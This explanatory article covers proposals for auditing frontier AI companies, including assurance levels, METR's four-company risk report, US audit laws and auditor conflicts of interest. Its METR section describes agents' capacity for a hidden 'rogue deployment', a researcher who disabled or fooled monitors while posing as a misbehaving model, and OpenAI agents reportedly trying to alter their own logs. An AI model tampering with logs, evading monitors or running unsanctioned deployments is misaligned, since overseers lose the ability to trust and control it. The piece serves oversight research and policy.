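An assessor who checked whether OpenAI really pauses training after an unanswered alert would be auditing the company rather than a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such audits routine at frontier developers. The auditors would see confidential information, check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards.

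Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for these audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in audits because insurers can use them to price risk, and employees of leading AI companies.

### Why one model is not enough

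An audit can be right about a model and still mislead readers about the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor may examine the best-known product and miss a riskier version that only staff or one customer can use. The company may change a setting after the audit, such as by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in a chat but completes it as a series of small steps. Or the public service may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

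In one real example, the bioweapon filters were off for Anthropic's contractor chats for eleven months. An auditor of Claude's public service could have found the filters working that whole time.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware records could reveal a large undisclosed training run, which would show up as computing time the company can't account for. Governance covers who makes decisions, who wrote each document and what incentives the writers had. Knowing this helps an auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence.

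The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The researchers compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that it covered all except those that involved other kinds of AI or did little harm. This is a useful check, but a database of past incidents can't reveal kinds of harm that have not happened yet. By the researchers' reading, the California and New York laws on frontier AI omit the social harms and companies' own policies only partly cover them, so an audit against those documents alone would largely miss them.

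### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell which kind of audit was done. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with the option of switching off its filters, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says |
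| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the internal workings of key systems, samples of test logs, safety cases, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, internal messages about safety, and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
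| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Apollo's four-month assignment at OpenAI looks closer to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covers only one kind of risk.

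The levels are easiest to compare using a single claim. A hypothetical company says it mitigated every serious hazard it found before releasing a model, and its hazard log lists 60 such hazards.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads a summary of the log and tries some of the mitigations on the model. The auditor could fairly conclude, "In three weeks of testing, we found no serious hazard on the company's list that lacked a mitigation." The auditor cannot reliably tell whether the list is complete or whether the company follows its documented procedure.

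At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, reads the records of the release decision and interviews the people who made it. The auditor could discover, for example, that somebody downgraded a hazard from serious to moderate the week before release. But the auditor still relies on samples. If three of the 60 hazards had no working mitigation and the auditor checked 20 at random, they would have a 29% chance of missing all three. The auditor could conclude that the company followed its release procedure and that the sampled mitigations worked, but not that all 60 hazards had working mitigations.

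An AAL-3 auditor can check all 60 and also look for hazards that never reached the log. Internal messages might show that an engineer reported a problem and a manager told her to leave it out. The auditor could say that the claim is very likely true, unless the company went to great lengths to deceive, for example by tampering with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to address such deception too. Separate teams would compare tamper-evident records with findings from surprise inspections, and employees could earn a reward for exposing a hidden system.

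Even at AAL-4, the claim covers only hazards that somebody found, so the auditor would have to assess the company's search for hazards separately.

### Why the highest levels are out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

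The main difficulty is showing that nothing is missing. Someone can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and neither leaves much trace. Compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips were doing, is a partial solution, but it would have to be very precise. If a company with 100,000 chips could account for 97% of their time, the other 3% would be about 2.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. That is more than enough to retrain an existing model to ignore its safeguards, so the accounts might rule out a large secret training run but not a small, dangerous one.

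Secrecy is another obstacle because the information that would convince an auditor is often what a company most needs to protect from thieves and competitors. Arms inspectors face the same problem. Cryptographic methods may eventually let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried related methods for confidential testing, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

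An audit's conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the model version and settings it depends on, and to expire when those change. Detecting these changes requires automatic monitoring, because a company may change its systems many times between auditors' visits. For now, the company could give resident auditors the same access as employees, as US nuclear plants and large banks do with their inspectors.

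Auditors will eventually have to rule out deception by AI models as well as by people. In January, the researchers thought they had at least a few months before models could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. By July, OpenAI's agents were trying to alter their own logs, though that was still far from defeating an audit.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the nearest thing so far to an assessment of whole companies. METR's earlier reviews each examined a single document from one developer. For this report, METR studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not the public could use the models.

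Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. It also provided confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which of their confidential facts METR could disclose, but the public report did not need their approval. They received a draft of it a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

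METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence much as a detective might:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks such as hacking METR's own systems, and information from the companies |
| Motive: would they try it? | Past incidents, including some that companies reported privately, and the incentives created by training |
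| Opportunity: would it work? | Details of each company's monitoring, and experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be |

METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. The best evidence about a model's opportunity to misbehave came from a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

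METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months, so it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The scope was wider than AAL-1 requires, but METR still had to take some important facts on trust. Its case for monitoring relied partly on the companies' assurance that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. That assurance does not rule out accidental grading of the reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed.

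METR is unusually frank about the limits of the arrangement. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in these terms suggests that the main finding is wrong, but they make the report less useful for holding any one company to account. For example, readers learn that monitoring systems varied in quality but get little help in working out which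 company had the worst one.

### What the law requires

None of the four companies had to take part. As of December 2026, American rules on frontier AI mostly require developers to write and publish documents and rarely require anyone outside the company to check them.

| Rule | Record | Publication | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 2026 | Safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports | The framework and transparency reports | None |
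| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | Annual reports by auditors who hold a state credential | Criteria for the credential | None; the credential is voluntary |
| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Auditors keep their reports for ten years | A register of auditors | None, but sets rules for audits that do happen |
| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Broadly similar to SB 53 | Broadly similar to SB 53 | Reportedly one audit, when a developer becomes large enough |
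| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Similar to SB 53, plus audit reports | Framework and redacted audit summaries | Every year from 2028 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Pledge to monitor models | None reported | Pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

SB 53 applies to the largest developers and protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, the newer laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate auditors and do not require developers to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. From January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California law must register. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the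 company within the past year. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations and say whether the company followed its own safety standards.

SB 813 gives developers a reason to volunteer for an audit, because an audit under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from a model. This could encourage thorough audits or superficial ones, depending on how closely courts examine them. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the state to publish its criteria for the SB 813 credential by 1 May 2027 and complete the initial work on the AB 1405 register by 1 December 2027.

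California does require independent audits in one narrower area. SB 1119, also signed in September, requires companion chatbot operators to get child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

New York's audit requirement is less certain than the others. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies. That audit would soon be out of date, because the company might release several new models within a year.

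Illinois has the strongest rule. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes yearly audits of developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing. The state receives the full reports. The auditors check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily, just as an employer in New York City can post a poor impact ratio and keep using its tool. While the bill was before the legislature, a representative of TechNet, an industry group, raised a related objection in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, saying that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That is a good reason to write standards, but auditors can check many specific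 promises without them, such as a promise to test every model before release.

California may go further. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations for minimum safety standards set by the state and compulsory outside verification during training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

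The federal government has chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House accord. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that President Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody has settled who will pay the evaluators, what they will see or whom they will report to. A company could keep the pledge by hiring a friendly firm for a one-week review without publishing anything about it.

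An earlier federal programme may have more force in practice. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that a June executive order on supposedly voluntary testing has become a licensing system, because the government has restricted access to new models though nobody knows what a developer must do to satisfy it. Without a known standard, a developer can't show that it complies. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the government's own testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

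OpenAI says it wants compulsory rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) supports the California, New York and Illinois laws but would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, with one set of standards for assessors. A single standard would save companies from repeating similar audits in several states. But if Congress set a weak standard and overrode state laws, Illinois could lose its yearly audit.

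### Who pays and who chooses

Companies generally choose their own evaluators and set the terms of their contracts. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, calls these contracts a possible conflict of interest.

Factors other than money can also weaken an independent evaluation. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it told readers that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools as part of a business relationship. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days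 with OpenAI's Astra before release. According to AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall, so readers can at least give the result less weight.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that competition between auditors will make this worse. Scholl compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one refused the top rating. The agencies held government certification, but any penalty for a bad rating would come years later and would not threaten the firm, while a strict agency lost business at once. Scholl expects AI auditors to meet the government's minimum and then compete on speed and price.

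Choosing among auditors' opinions can produce wrong approvals even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of four auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system. A company that has to accept the first opinion gets a wrong approval 20% of the time. If it can privately consult all four and publish the most favorable opinion, the chance rises to 59% (1 − 0.8^4), assuming their errors are independent.

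The comparison is limited because there are only a few frontier developers, so outsiders would more easily notice one changing auditors, provided somebody publishes who audits whom. But Scholl is right about the incentives. A buyer who mainly wants a capable model may not object to a lenient audit, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's expert panel recommended licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign them. The panel included Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise an earlier proposal for private AI regulators that Scholl criticises. Assignment would stop companies from choosing auditors they expect to give a favourable opinion. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove auditors' reason to compete by improving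 their methods. A simple lottery would have this effect, but the state could instead give more work to auditors whose findings were confirmed when another team repeated the audit.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an overseer for auditors, modelled on the US board that has inspected public companies' auditors since the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits, and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Individuals would earn certificates in specialities such as biosecurity. These measures would give auditors something to lose, which the rating agencies lacked. They are not a complete answer, because financial auditors still struggle with conflicts of interest under such a board.

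Changing who pays for audits would address the conflict more directly. The options include a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate results, but only about losses they would cover, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that insurance suits the most uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A levy doesn't have this limit, but someone would have to keep the industry from influencing how the money is spent. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well each works.

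A common safeguard in other industries is to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If all clients paid the same amount, an auditor would need at least seven to stay under 15% and ten to reach 10%. There may not be enough frontier developers for that, in which case a specialist auditor would have to take other work or accept a weaker rule.

### Who may publish

A financially independent auditor can still have little effect if the company controls the report. An opinion column in the Financial Express proposes that companies could correct errors and identify security risks, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published version would record the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any important disagreement. This would improve on METR's arrangement, in which the companies decided which confidential facts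 could appear.

Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could publish a summary if the auditor confirmed it was fair. Illinois will have both the full and redacted versions of each audit, so officials there could check whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a bad result.

### Whether there are enough auditors

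At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Apollo has six people investigating one kind of risk at OpenAI. If a full audit needed four teams of that size, auditing ten companies at once would take 240 people, which could be most of the field.

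The Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was satisfied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Accounting firms know how to examine records and interview staff, so they could check whether a company followed its release procedure, but they would probably need help to judge whether a model had recognised that it was being tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a lead auditor hire specialists, and training academic researchers who have the technical skills. They also warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply would encourage auditors to cut corners. Illinois lawmakers moved their law's main requirements from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors an extra year to recruit and the state time to decide what a good audit should contain.
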